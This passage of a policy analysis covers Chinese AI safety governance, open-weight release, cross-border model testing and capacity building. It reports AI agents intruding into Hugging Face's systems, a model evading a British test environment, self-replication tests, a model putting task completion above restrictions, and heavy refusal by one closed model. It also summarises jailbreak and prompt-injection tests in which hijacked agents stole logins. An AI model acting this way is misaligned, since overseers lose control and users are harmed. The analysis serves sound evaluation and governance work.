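After release, the developer can watch public copies for signs of misuse, share warnings with other companies and use hidden markers to trace altered versions to their source. Hosting platforms can check users' identities and monitor their activity. If a published model later turns out to be in the red zone, the developer and the platforms can only try to limit the damage.

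### An imagined release

Suppose a company has a model that is good at finding flaws in software. The version on the company's website refuses 95 of 100 requests to write a working attack. The company retrains a copy on a few dozen harmful examples, and the copy refuses almost nothing. It writes working attacks for 40 of 100 known software flaws.

The best open model already available can carry out 15 successful attacks after the same treatment, and a leading closed model can carry out 60, but only for customers whose identity its owner has checked. At 40, the new model is well below the closed frontier, so the framework requires only light checks, and the company might do no more than that. A criminal who cannot pass the identity check cannot use the closed model, so for him the release would raise the number of successful attacks from 15 to 40. Marginal risk should be measured against what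 attackers can actually use, and the framework's comparison with the closed frontier can obscure this.

The company puts the model in the yellow zone and gives it to approved security teams first. Over three months, they use it to find flaws in widely used software and write patches. The model is as capable as before, but society is better able to withstand it. But many hospitals and small firms have not installed the patches.

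On a strict reading of the framework, the company should keep the weights private and offer the model through its hosted service, because an altered version could still do unacceptable harm. But researchers outside the approved group would then have to wait, as would users who can't send their data to the company. The formula that gives safety and development equal weight does not determine how long they should wait, and without numerical thresholds, a less cautious company could look at the same results and release the weights.

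If a company released a model's weights, someone might soon upload a version without safeguards. The hosting platform could delete that version, but anyone who had downloaded it could upload it elsewhere. The company could use what it learned to make its next model safer, but the released model would stay in circulation.

### What GLM-5.2 did for defenders and attackers

The best real example of a defensive benefit came in July 2026. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, discovered that AI agents had broken into part of its systems. OpenAI later announced that two of its models were responsible (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*).

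Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company analyzed a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands. The company first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. AI agents read the log and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

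This is good evidence that open weights can help defenders in an emergency, although it is a single case from a company whose business depends on open models. Closed providers could reduce the first problem by approving security teams in advance. Defenders have a harder time keeping sensitive data in-house without a model they can run themselves. Hugging Face added that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

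Other tests of GLM-5.2 support Bengio's side. CAISI (2026), the American counterpart to the British institute, found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, but CAISI noted that people who run an open model themselves can get around its safeguards.

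CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but SaferAI, a non-profit, reached a similar conclusion. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed American model, refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test.

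GLM-5.2 worried SaferAI because it would work on attack code, and Hugging Face probably found it useful for much the same reason. Outsiders could detect the weakness, as Fu predicted, but Z.ai cannot repair the copies that other people already have.

### The decision to leave out loss of control

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse than closed release does. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. Loss of control is still among the red lines that their framework takes from the general framework, so developers still have to watch for it.

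The July intrusion gives their decision some support, because the models that escaped were OpenAI's and not open-weight ones, which shows that keeping weights private does not guarantee control. Open weights also help researchers look inside models for signs of deception, which could reduce the danger.

The Straits Times reported that a Chinese open-weight model evaded a British test environment in August 2026. This shows that open models can have the problem too, but not that openness makes it worse.

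Still, there are good reasons to expect that it could. An important part of control is being able to stop a system, and no developer can stop a model that thousands of strangers are running. A closed model that tried to copy itself to other machines, as in Shanghai AI Lab's self-replication tests, would first have to steal its own weights, while an open one could download them. Further training could also remove whatever made a model accept correction from people.

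The framework itself contains some of this reasoning. It warns that retraining can accidentally weaken safeguards. Its governance section also raises a concern about loss of control, without calling it that, by asking developers to disclose how they monitor a model's internal reasoning in case the model hides a harmful intention behind harmless answers.

Tse and colleagues may well be right that the evidence for loss of control is thin. But elsewhere they ask developers to be more cautious because nobody can reverse a release, and that reason applies at least as strongly to loss of control. If strong evidence arrives only after a model has escaped, it will be too late to recall the weights. Listing the risk and marking the evidence as weak would have been more consistent.

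### A developer among the authors

Three of the framework's eight contributors work for Z.ai, which profits from publishing the kind of model the framework covers. Involving the company's engineers makes sense because they know what developers can realistically do. The framework also states that current safeguards usually fail against determined tampering and places greater demands on open developers than on closed ones, so it does not simply promote openness.

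Tse and colleagues' choice of examples is less reassuring. They cite a British government analysis of open models, but not CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. They also present Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as an example of careful practice. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company announced on 14 August 2026 that it would delay the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai gave selected security partners access first and released the weights on 28 August.

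The delay was a meaningful step for a Chinese developer. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner is well placed to know, but his employer later wrote the framework with Z.ai, and he gave feedback on it.

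The framework says that Z.ai published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The framework's source is a statement that Z.ai posted on 14 August, two weeks before the release, so it can show only what the company planned to do. The model card reports many capability scores but no safety evaluation results, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the model passed or what would have counted as failing.

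Before the tests were finished, Z.ai had also announced how long the delay would be. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), another proposal for releasing open models in stages, would base each release decision on demonstrated safety. A developer could follow that approach and still set a date in advance, but only if it were willing to postpone the release when safety had not been demonstrated by then.

The Chinese state has not decided how much freedom to give open-model developers. An informal draft law that Chinese experts published in March 2024 would have exempted some open-source models from many legal requirements, according to ChinaTalk. The standards committee TC260 has since called for stronger safety measures in the open-source community, including clear lists of prohibited uses. By the time Xi spoke at the World AI Conference in July 2026, DigiChina's *Forum* was noting media reports that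 China might restrict access to some of its open models.

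## Testing standards that other countries can accept

Any government can download and test a model whose weights are public, and two governments may publish different results. To deal with this, Chinese institutions have called for shared standards, open methods and joint tests. The goal is usually called interoperable testing, in which one country documents its tests well enough that another can compare, reproduce and use the results. But people use "interoperable" for several aims, some much harder to reach than others.

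### Four meanings of "interoperable"

From the least to the most demanding, the word can mean:

1. *Shared vocabulary.* Testers in both countries mean the same thing by terms such as "jailbreak", "refusal" and "loss of control".
2. *Comparable test conditions.* Testers set up their tests in the same way, or describe the differences well enough for a reader to allow for them.
3. *Repeatable results.* A second team can run the same test on the same model and get the same result, within a stated margin of error.
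4. *Mutual recognition.* One country accepts another's test result or certificate without repeating the test.

The first three mainly require science and record-keeping, but mutual recognition also requires a political decision, because a regulator gives up the chance to check for itself.

Governments routinely make that decision for other products. Under an arrangement set up by the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation, each participating country, including China, has an accreditation body that checks whether testing laboratories are competent, and these bodies check one another. An importer can then rely on a foreign laboratory's report about lead in paint, for example. This works because chemists agree on how to measure lead, but nobody has an equally settled method for measuring whether a model would help someone make a pathogen.

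Few countries are ready for mutual recognition in AI. Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's group used public information to assess 24 countries, including China and the United States, for the World Internet Conference report. The group found that 14 had relatively stable arrangements for joining international mechanisms and sharing evaluation protocols. Fewer than 30 percent had such arrangements for recognising certificates, resolving disputes and enforcing rules across borders.

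A regulator can also recognise only part of a foreign certificate. For example, it might accept the laboratory's measurements but apply its own limit to them. This could suit AI well, since two countries may agree on how often a model refuses dangerous requests but disagree on how often it should.

### What the Chinese texts ask for

CnAISDA's Paris initiative of February 2025 is the least demanding. Its fourth point calls for research institutions, companies and governments to share information about safety standards, regulation and research, and for standards organisations to work together. This would help develop a shared vocabulary and might lead to comparable test conditions. The point does not mention repeating tests or accepting foreign results.

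The fifth point differs between the English and Chinese versions. In the English text reprinted by Singer and colleagues, the founders want expert panels for "risk identification and assessment". The Chinese has 测试评估, "testing and evaluation", which suggests that the panels would design or run tests as well as write reports about risk. The Chinese version also calls for the supply of technical tools, while the English mentions only their exchange. Neither version specifies whose tools the panels would use.

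Andrew Yao asked for more at CnAISDA's workshop in July 2026. According to a paraphrase by the Institute for AI International Governance, he argued that AI safety cannot come from isolation and that open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations build trust. His argument covers the first three meanings. Mutual recognition of standards was on the agenda for the open discussion, but two countries could declare their standards equivalent and still distrust each other's laboratories.

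Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group covers all four meanings and puts them in order. It wants countries to start by exchanging methods and running joint evaluations, then "gradually explore mutual recognition of results". The order makes sense because joint tests show each side how the other works before either has to rely on the other's results. But "explore" is cautious, and the group does not propose a date for mutual recognition or say how good the evidence would have to be.

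These views come from a network of institutions, a scientist and a group of experts, and they don't commit any Chinese regulator to accept a foreign test. Developers still have to file their models with the CAC before launching them in China.

### One model, two honest results

Two countries can report different refusal rates for the same model if their test conditions differ. Suppose that countries A and B test a model with the same 100 dangerous requests. Country A makes each request once, and the model refuses 95 of them, so A reports a refusal rate of 95 percent. Country B makes each request up to ten times, counts a failure if the model gives a dangerous answer even once, and reports a refusal rate of 60 percent.

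Both countries are telling the truth, and their results may agree exactly. If the model has a 5 percent chance of answering on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it refuses *n* times in a row is 0.95 to the power of *n*. This is about 0.60 for ten attempts and 0.08 for 50.

Country A still could not have worked out B's figure from its own. If five of the 100 requests always got a dangerous answer and the other 95 never did, the model would score 95 percent in both tests, however often B asked. Real attackers also learn from each refusal and change their wording, so their attempts are not independent, and a dangerous answer usually becomes more likely.

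Suppose both countries require a refusal rate of at least 90 percent, and the model passes A's single-attempt test but fails B's repeated test. If B had agreed to recognise A's certificates, it would have admitted the model anyway. Under an agreement to recognise only A's measurements, B could have accepted the single-attempt figure and run the repeated test itself.

The better test depends on the danger. A single attempt reasonably represents a curious user who gives up after a refusal. Someone who wants to build a weapon will keep trying, and can write a program to automate the attempts, so repeated attempts are a better test for catastrophic misuse. Shanghai AI Lab acknowledged that its 2025 tests had a related limit, because a fixed set of questions cannot capture what someone could achieve with AI help over a long period.

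The example is close to a real Chinese rule. The section on refusals in TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services, translated by CSET, required a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of questions that it should not answer. The model also had to refuse no more than 5 percent of ordinary questions, so a developer could not pass with a model that refuses everything. The invented model would meet the first requirement, but the share of questions refused does not measure what happens when a user asks the same question ten times.

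### What a shared protocol would have to fix

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group wants evaluation protocols to cover the classification of risks, the test conditions and the presentation of results. In practice, two teams would have to agree on at least the following:

- *The system:* which version of the model they are testing, with which instructions, filters and tools. A model that can search the web may find information it never learned.
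- *The requests:* how many there are, on which dangers and in which languages, and whether the developer could have trained the model on them.
- *The attacker:* how many attempts, how much time and computing power, and which jailbreaks the testers may use. For an open-weight model, they must also decide whether to allow further training.
- *The grading:* what counts as a dangerous answer, including one that is partly wrong, and whether a person or another model decides.
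- *The settings:* how much randomness there is in the model's answers and how long it may reason before replying.
- *The report:* the number of tests, the margin of error and any failed runs. With 100 requests, a refusal rate of 95 percent has a margin of roughly four percentage points either way.
- *The expiry date:* which updates to the model or its safeguards make the old result invalid.

The group also wants evaluators to separate a model's inherent capabilities from the risk that remains after the developer adds safeguards. If one country tests the bare model and the other tests the finished service, their conclusions could differ even if their procedures are otherwise identical.

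The more details of the protocol the two sides fix, the easier it is for a developer to prepare its model for exactly that test. To deal with this, the two sides could agree on the rules but draw fresh requests each time, though their results would then match less closely.

### The tests and standards China offers

The Safety Capability Maturity Model, which Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Laboratory presented at the July 2026 workshop, is the most unusual of the Chinese tools. Maturity models come from software engineering, where they grade an organisation's procedures, typically on a scale from improvised to measured and continually improved. A high grade would mean that a developer manages safety well, but not that any particular model is safe.

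That limitation may make the maturity model easier to share. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (Fort, 2024) distinguishes standards for how an organisation works from standards for testing a product. Fort thinks agreement between the United States and China is most promising on the first kind, such as plans for responding to incidents, because these standards can build trust and set a minimum level of safety. She thinks safety thresholds for frontier models are better suited to countries with similar values and appetite for risk. If she is right, foreign institutes are more likely to accept a Chinese method of grading a company's safety procedures than a Chinese assessment of its model. But the workshop report gives no levels or criteria for the maturity model, and a foreign institute would need both to apply it.

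Tsinghua's work is closer to ordinary testing. Yao presented his team's work on safety benchmarks and on automating frontier AI evaluation, and his colleague Xu Wei also gave a talk on benchmarks. Automation makes tests easier to repeat, which fits Yao's call for reproducible evaluations. Other countries could judge how reproducible the team's evaluations are if the team published its code, test conditions and enough sample questions to check the grading.

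CAICT has the most experience of testing companies' products. It led the release of the revised company commitments at the World AI Conference in July 2025, and said it would work with the signatories to implement them through disclosure and testing. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, it acknowledged that safety testing was becoming harder and that defences were still exploratory.

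The newest programme comes from the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another institute under the industry ministry. In July 2026 it invited companies and experts to help build a benchmark, arguing that existing frameworks did not meet the needs of safety governance. Chen lists the benchmark's six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The centre plans to combine human checks with stress tests and automated fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of unusual inputs.

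The planned benchmark covers 31 risks in five categories. The national standard for generative AI services, which emphasises political content, also lists 31 risks, so the centre probably took its list from there. If so, the benchmark will help Chinese companies show they comply with Chinese rules, but much of it will be of little use to foreign regulators. None of the six dimensions is specifically about weapons or loss of control.

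Chinese institutions also lack comparable tests among themselves. Tong and colleagues at Beijing-AISI and the researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory evaluated different dangers using different tasks, so their scores are not on a common scale. Agreeing on a domestic protocol would make it easier to propose one to other countries. Regulators have begun to standardise some of this work, including through a planned mandatory standard for AI agents.

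Foreign testers have very few published Chinese results to repeat or compare with their own. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. None of the companies had released a frontier text model with public test results for all three of cyberattacks, biology and loss of control. The companies may have tested more in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

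One practical sign of acceptance would be foreign developers choosing to report their scores on Chinese benchmarks. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group counts such adoption as an indicator of a country's readiness and looks for it in the documents that companies publish with their models.

### The international network

Governments outside China have been working on the same problem since November 2024, when the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network's founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

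The network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name drops "safety", as the American institute had already done, but it describes the work better. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has refocused on the science of evaluation.

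The network's joint tests have been useful mainly for showing what can go wrong in testing. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers led an evaluation of one of Meta's Llama models and found that small differences in method could change the results. In the second, in early 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of automated graders both varied by language. A country that tests a model only in English could therefore find it safer than a country that tests it in another language.

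The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The participants focused more on how to run such tests than on how the models scored. Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots because each step changes the information the agent receives next, so a small early difference can lead to a completely different outcome.

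In February 2026 the network published a list of key practices and open questions for automated evaluations, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* reports. The consensus covers how to test, but it does not set a score that a model must reach or oblige members to accept one another's results.

The members continued this work at a meeting in Seoul, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*. Their guide, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), covers the steps of an automated test: designing the protocol, running experiments to draw out the model's full ability, writing the code, running the test while tracking the results, and looking for errors. Without these experiments, a model may fail a task only because the tester asked badly, so two countries that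 put different amounts of effort into them will report different abilities for the same model.

Another language model often grades the answers. This lets testers process far more answers and grade different models consistently, but it adds a source of disagreement because updating the grader can change a test's result.

The network is addressing a basic weakness in AI evaluation. NIST has acknowledged that many evaluations do not state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement was valid. Its draft guidance, NIST AI 800-2, covers automated benchmark tests and warns that they cannot meet every objective of an evaluation. So even among friendly governments, the network's members are still mostly working on the second and third meanings of "interoperable".

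### China's relation to the network

There is no public sign that China has joined the network since its launch, but Chinese experts attended part of the first meeting, and the British institute has approached Chinese organisations.

Singapore, a founding member of the network, has gone furthest. Singer and colleagues report that it has worked with BAAI on red-teaming, which shows that a member government can do technical safety work with a Chinese laboratory. This work does not commit Singapore to accepting BAAI's results. Red-teaming is a good place to start because the two sides can learn from each other's attacks without agreeing on a pass mark.

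Chinese institutions can also use much of the network's work without joining. The best-practice document is public, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has already run tests with the British institute's software. But outside the network, they miss the chance to influence its methods and to compare unexpected results with the people who produced them. The network also tests models in Mandarin without the participation of China, which has the most Mandarin speakers.

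The alternative is a standards body that already includes China. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint committee on AI in which each national delegation has an equal vote. Fort rates such broad bodies high on legitimacy but low on speed and expertise. They typically revise standards every five years, while a jailbreak can become obsolete in weeks. A durable standard could specify what testers must record and report, and a separate document that experts update more often could specify which attacks to use.

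### Results too dangerous to share

Tests of the most dangerous capabilities are the hardest to share openly. To repeat a test of biological knowledge, a foreign team needs the questions, the correct answers and the model's replies. A reply that explains how to correct a failed experiment with a pathogen is itself hazardous. Publishing the questions would also let developers train on them, which could raise scores without making any model safer.

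Another reason for governments to keep tests secret is that a test of whether a model can hack into a power station reveals what the testers know about power stations. Singer and colleagues note that American policymakers are wary of technical cooperation with China partly because it might inadvertently improve abilities with military uses.

Yao's demand for open methods and reproducible evaluations therefore can't apply in full to the most serious risks. Testers could publish the rules and the grading scheme but keep the questions secret. They could also use harmless stand-ins, such as a procedure that requires similar skills but uses a harmless microbe. But someone has to show that success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one, and that evidence may be secret too.

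Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group suggests joint red-teaming under controlled conditions. It would also explore hardware attestation, in which a chip produces evidence of which software it ran, and audits that protect private data. These methods might one day let a foreign inspector confirm that a laboratory ran the agreed test on the agreed model without seeing the questions, but they would not show whether the test was a good one.

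Mutual recognition requires less disclosure than repeating the tests, because a country that accepts another's certificate doesn't need to see the dangerous details. But it requires more trust, and the countries with the most dangerous secrets generally trust each other least.

### BAAI and the Entity List

The United States added BAAI to its Entity List in March 2025, which adds a legal obstacle to joint testing. Exporters generally need a licence to send listed organisations goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. Published research normally falls outside those rules, so an American can read BAAI's papers and BAAI can read the network's guidance. But an American laboratory would need legal advice before sending BAAI private test questions or unpublished testing software, and many will decide that a joint test isn't worth the trouble.

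The rules also affect other countries because they can cover American software and technology that a third country passes on. Singapore can work with BAAI, but it would have to be careful about sharing American-made tools.

The listing applies to BAAI and not to CnAISDA, so an American institute could still approach Tsinghua or CAICT, after checking whether they are also listed. But it excludes BAAI, an obvious partner for red-teaming. Among developers, Z.ai has been on the list since January 2025, under its earlier name, Zhipu.

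### The American tests of DeepSeek

American testers have been able to evaluate Chinese models without Chinese cooperation because they can download the models. In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks.

In one test, CAISI combined openly malicious requests with a common jailbreak. DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 percent of them, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. In another test, CAISI planted malicious instructions where an AI agent would find them while working for a user. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow them as agents built on the American models. In the simulation, the hijacked agents sent fraudulent emails, ran malicious software and stole login details.

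Small differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the exact numbers depend on the jailbreak. Developers learn to block common jailbreaks, so a less familiar one might have raised the American figure. CAISI's result is good evidence that DeepSeek's model was poorly defended against a known attack, but it does not show how well either country's models would resist the best attackers. Tests of downloaded weights also can't show how well DeepSeek's own online service is protected, since the company can add filters there.

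CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it considered inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and found that DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the American ones. The two governments are unlikely ever to agree on how to score such answers, because a model that contradicts the Party on a sensitive subject may fail under the Chinese standard. An answer that a model needs to give to pass in China could therefore count against it in CAISI's evaluation.

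The two sides may measure the answers accurately and still disagree about which ones are harmful, so a better protocol would not remove this conflict. The practical solution is to limit mutual recognition to dangers that both governments name and exclude political content. These dangers include the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sheehan and Singer found that China's 2025 risk framework covers such misuse, despite what they call its "unwavering focus" on information content. A Chinese and an American laboratory could compare results on those dangers while each government kept its own rules on speech.

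### Who can be trusted to test

Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, presented the DeepSeek evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI is part of his department, and his remarks gave Chinese readers reason to see the tests as promotion of American products. A tester with a political motive can still be right, but others will want to see how it ran the tests.

Chinese state media have expressed the same suspicion about American safety proposals more generally. When American executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, a China Daily editorial compared their plan to a club that writes its rules before announcing the guest list. It added that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global", as quoted in Channel NewsAsia's version of the Reuters report on loss of control. The editorial was about a different proposal, but its complaint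 applies equally to the testing network.

Fangcun AI, a Chinese AI safety company, has since assessed DeepSeek more favourably. It tested version 4.1 and found substantial improvements over earlier models, with results close to or equal to those of leading closed models in several areas. It also found cases in which the model prioritised finishing a task over following restrictions. Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun's chief executive, Li Xiaojian, considered these problems common in the industry, not specific to DeepSeek.

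Fangcun tested a newer model than CAISI did, so its results do not refute CAISI's. DeepSeek may have improved its safeguards, Fangcun may have used easier attacks, or both. To find out, one team would have to run the other's test on the same version. Foreign readers also have reasons to be cautious about Fangcun, because it has a commercial interest in safety testing and a state-run newspaper publicized its work. But Fangcun also published a criticism of one of China's most admired companies, which it probably would have left out if it only wanted publicity.

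Chinese researchers are less able to check American test results than Americans are to check Chinese ones. Anyone can repeat CAISI's tests on a downloadable Chinese model, while Chinese researchers who doubt a claim about a closed American model can check it only through the access the company allows. Li made a similar point about independent researchers in general. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Beijing-AISI have tested closed American models from the outside, but they could not inspect or retrain them. A Chinese institute asked to recognise American results would therefore have to take more on trust than an American institute asked to recognise Chinese results.

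Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's group wants evaluators to disclose their uncertainties and conflicts of interest. Disclosure is sensible, but it won't by itself persuade a government that already believes its rival is biased. Agreement between testers with different interests is more convincing. CAISI's criticism of GLM-5.2's safeguards, for example, became harder to dismiss when SaferAI, a non-profit, reached a similar conclusion.

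A joint trial could apply the same principle from the start. Teams from China, the United States and a third country such as Singapore could each test one Chinese and one American open-weight model on harmless stand-in tasks, using public software. They would agree on the protocol first and exchange sealed results before discussing them. If the results differed, the teams could examine the runs together to find out why. Each government would learn whether the other two could get the same results from the same models, without having to accept another's certificate.

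## Capacity building for developing countries

Most governments could not take part in such a trial, because they have no laboratory that can test a frontier model. In the sixth and last point of its Paris initiative, CnAISDA asks the leaders in AI to help these countries with infrastructure, cooperation platforms, shared testing platforms and policy exchanges.

The initiative's two versions differ here too. The Chinese text refers to developing countries, while the English refers to "AI-developing nations", which could also mean nations that develop AI, such as the United States and China. The founders presumably meant developing countries.

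### Developing, using and governing AI

Capacity building means helping a country develop, use or govern AI on its own. A country can have one of these abilities without the others.

Suppose a health ministry receives a model that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis. If nurses can run the model and know when to doubt it, the country has the capacity to *use* AI. If local engineers can retrain it on local patients or build a replacement, the country has some capacity to *develop* AI. If a regulator can measure how often the model misses the disease and withdraw it from clinics when it misses too many cases, the country has the capacity to *govern* AI. The nurses might learn their part in a week, but the engineers and regulators need years of training, and salaries good enough to keep them from leaving.

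Helping a country build one ability can make its lack of another more harmful. If a health ministry puts an AI model in every clinic before anyone can check it, a fault will affect far more patients by the time somebody notices.

In the Paris initiative, shared testing platforms and policy exchanges would help countries govern AI. Infrastructure would mainly help them use AI, or develop it if there is enough computing power to train models. "Cooperation platforms" could serve any of these three purposes. So about half the list is about governance, as one would expect from a group with so many safety specialists.

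When the audience at the launch in Paris asked how developing countries could take part in AI governance, Andrew Yao proposed sending their students and scholars to technologically advanced regions, according to the Institute for AI International Governance. This would build the countries' capacity to develop AI, provided that the students went home afterwards. He also wanted a dialogue between developing countries and the leaders in AI, which is closer to the question about governance.

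The World Internet Conference report of November 2026 makes more practical proposals. It recommends low-cost public tools, materials in local languages, regional training and long-term technical support. Countries would identify their own needs and help to develop and maintain the tools. The report proposes measuring success by whether people use, maintain and update the tools, which is a much better measure than how many people attended a course.

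### Do leading countries owe help?

The case for helping, as Chinese officials and institutions make it, comes to this:

1. AI risks cross borders, so weak governance in any country endangers all of them.
2. Exclusion from AI is itself an injustice.
3. Countries that lead in AI therefore owe help to those that do not.

The argument that AI risks cross borders is strongest for misuse. Scammers using cloned voices can call victims anywhere in the world from a country whose police cannot trace those voices. The World Internet Conference report also lists jailbreaks and flaws in AI agent software, which can spread across systems faster than one company or region can track.

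The case for capacity building is much weaker for loss of control. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who directs the Global AI Risks Initiative at a Canadian think tank, told the Paris event that extreme risks depend more on coordination among the major countries with the most advanced technology. A new law in Lesotho would do little about a model that escaped from a laboratory in California or Hangzhou. This could change if developers began training models in countries with few rules, but for now the risk of losing control gives the leading countries a reason to improve their own governance first.

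The argument that AI risks cross borders supports helping developing countries govern AI, but not giving them powerful AI tools alone. If weak governance is the danger, providing those tools without the means to police them could increase it.

In his speech to the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi Jinping called for help with capacity building to prevent a "new historical injustice in AI" (Xinhua, *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body*, 2026). In September, Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin warned that AI might widen inequality if a few countries and companies monopolised its resources, and that conflict and instability would then intensify (Global Times, *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value*).

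A country's lack of AI may be an injustice or a misfortune, depending partly on the cause. Many countries cannot run large data centres because they lack reliable electricity, a problem AI companies did not create. A country has a stronger complaint if another government stops it from buying chips it could afford. Xi also made this complaint when he opposed the "overstretching" of national security in AI. China is the main target of American chip controls, so it is also defending its own interests when it speaks for excluded countries. The same complaint would also apply to China's own proposal of October 2026 to control exports of some AI technologies.

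Countries can also be absent from decisions about AI. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). This claim is easier to defend, because people who may suffer from a decision should have a say in it, whether or not their country has an AI industry. But a seat is of limited use to a delegation that cannot judge the technical claims it hears, so there is good reason to train its members.

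Injustice is a better reason than shared danger to conclude that leading countries *owe* help. A country that fears foreign scammers has a selfish reason to help, and would sensibly start where most scams originate, even if those places are not the poorest. If help is instead owed as a matter of justice, the countries giving it don't get to choose its form, and poorer countries should have the main say over which kind of capacity they receive. Neither reason determines how much help would be enough, so a rich country could accept both and still offer very little, such as ten training places.

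Liu gave the fullest government version of the position. He said the key was helping developing countries acquire the underlying capabilities for autonomous development, rather than one-sided provision, so that AI could solve real problems. He added that all countries needed to improve their governance at the same time. His statement covers all three kinds of capacity, and what China has offered so far can be judged against it.

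### What China has offered

In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, a Chinese proposal on international cooperation in AI capacity building. The resolution is non-binding, but it gave later Chinese programmes some UN backing. That September China published its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. In December China and Zambia launched a "group of friends" at the UN, an informal group of countries that promote a shared cause.

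From 7 to 12 September 2026, Peking University hosted a foreign ministry training workshop for representatives of 37 countries, with discussions and site visits. A week is long enough to meet Chinese experts and learn the main ideas, but too short to become competent at testing AI models.

Xi promised much more in July, when he offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. If China divided them equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, each country would get seven or eight places a year. That could train the core staff of a small regulator if the courses were long and covered regulation, but Xinhua's report doesn't give their length or subjects.

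Xi's other promises were mostly about using AI. China will let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI system for weather warnings. It will also develop centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS.

Fudan University in Shanghai has launched its own programme for visiting scholars from the Global South, its vice-president Chen Zhimin said in *World AI Conference*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. He also said that Fudan's new research reports would present the views of China and the Global South. Those views are not always the same. Fudan University's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026) describes a discussion at the same forum among members of a Global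 AI Capacity Development Network.

| Proposal or programme | Who made it | Kind of capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing platforms and policy exchanges | CnAISDA | Governing |
| Study in technologically advanced regions | Andrew Yao | Developing |
| Low-cost evaluation tools and local-language materials | World Internet Conference's writing group | Governing |
| Weather warnings for 30 countries | Chinese government | Using |
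| Application centres with six regional groups | Chinese government | Using |
| 5,000 training and seminar places | Chinese government | Not specified |

The safety specialists have mostly proposed helping developing countries govern AI, while the government's most specific promises are about helping them use it. MAZU's storm warnings can save lives, but wider use of AI does not by itself address the cross-border risks in the first step of the argument.

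### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the most ambitious of the Chinese projects. Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at the Asia-Pacific summit in South Korea that autumn. By June 2026 China was stepping up its preparations and inviting all parties to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026).

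Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July. RIA Novosti (2026), a Russian state news agency, named them all:

- *Africa:* Algeria, Cameroon, Congo, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
- *Asia:* Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- *Europe:* Belarus, Russia and Serbia
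- *Latin America:* Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela

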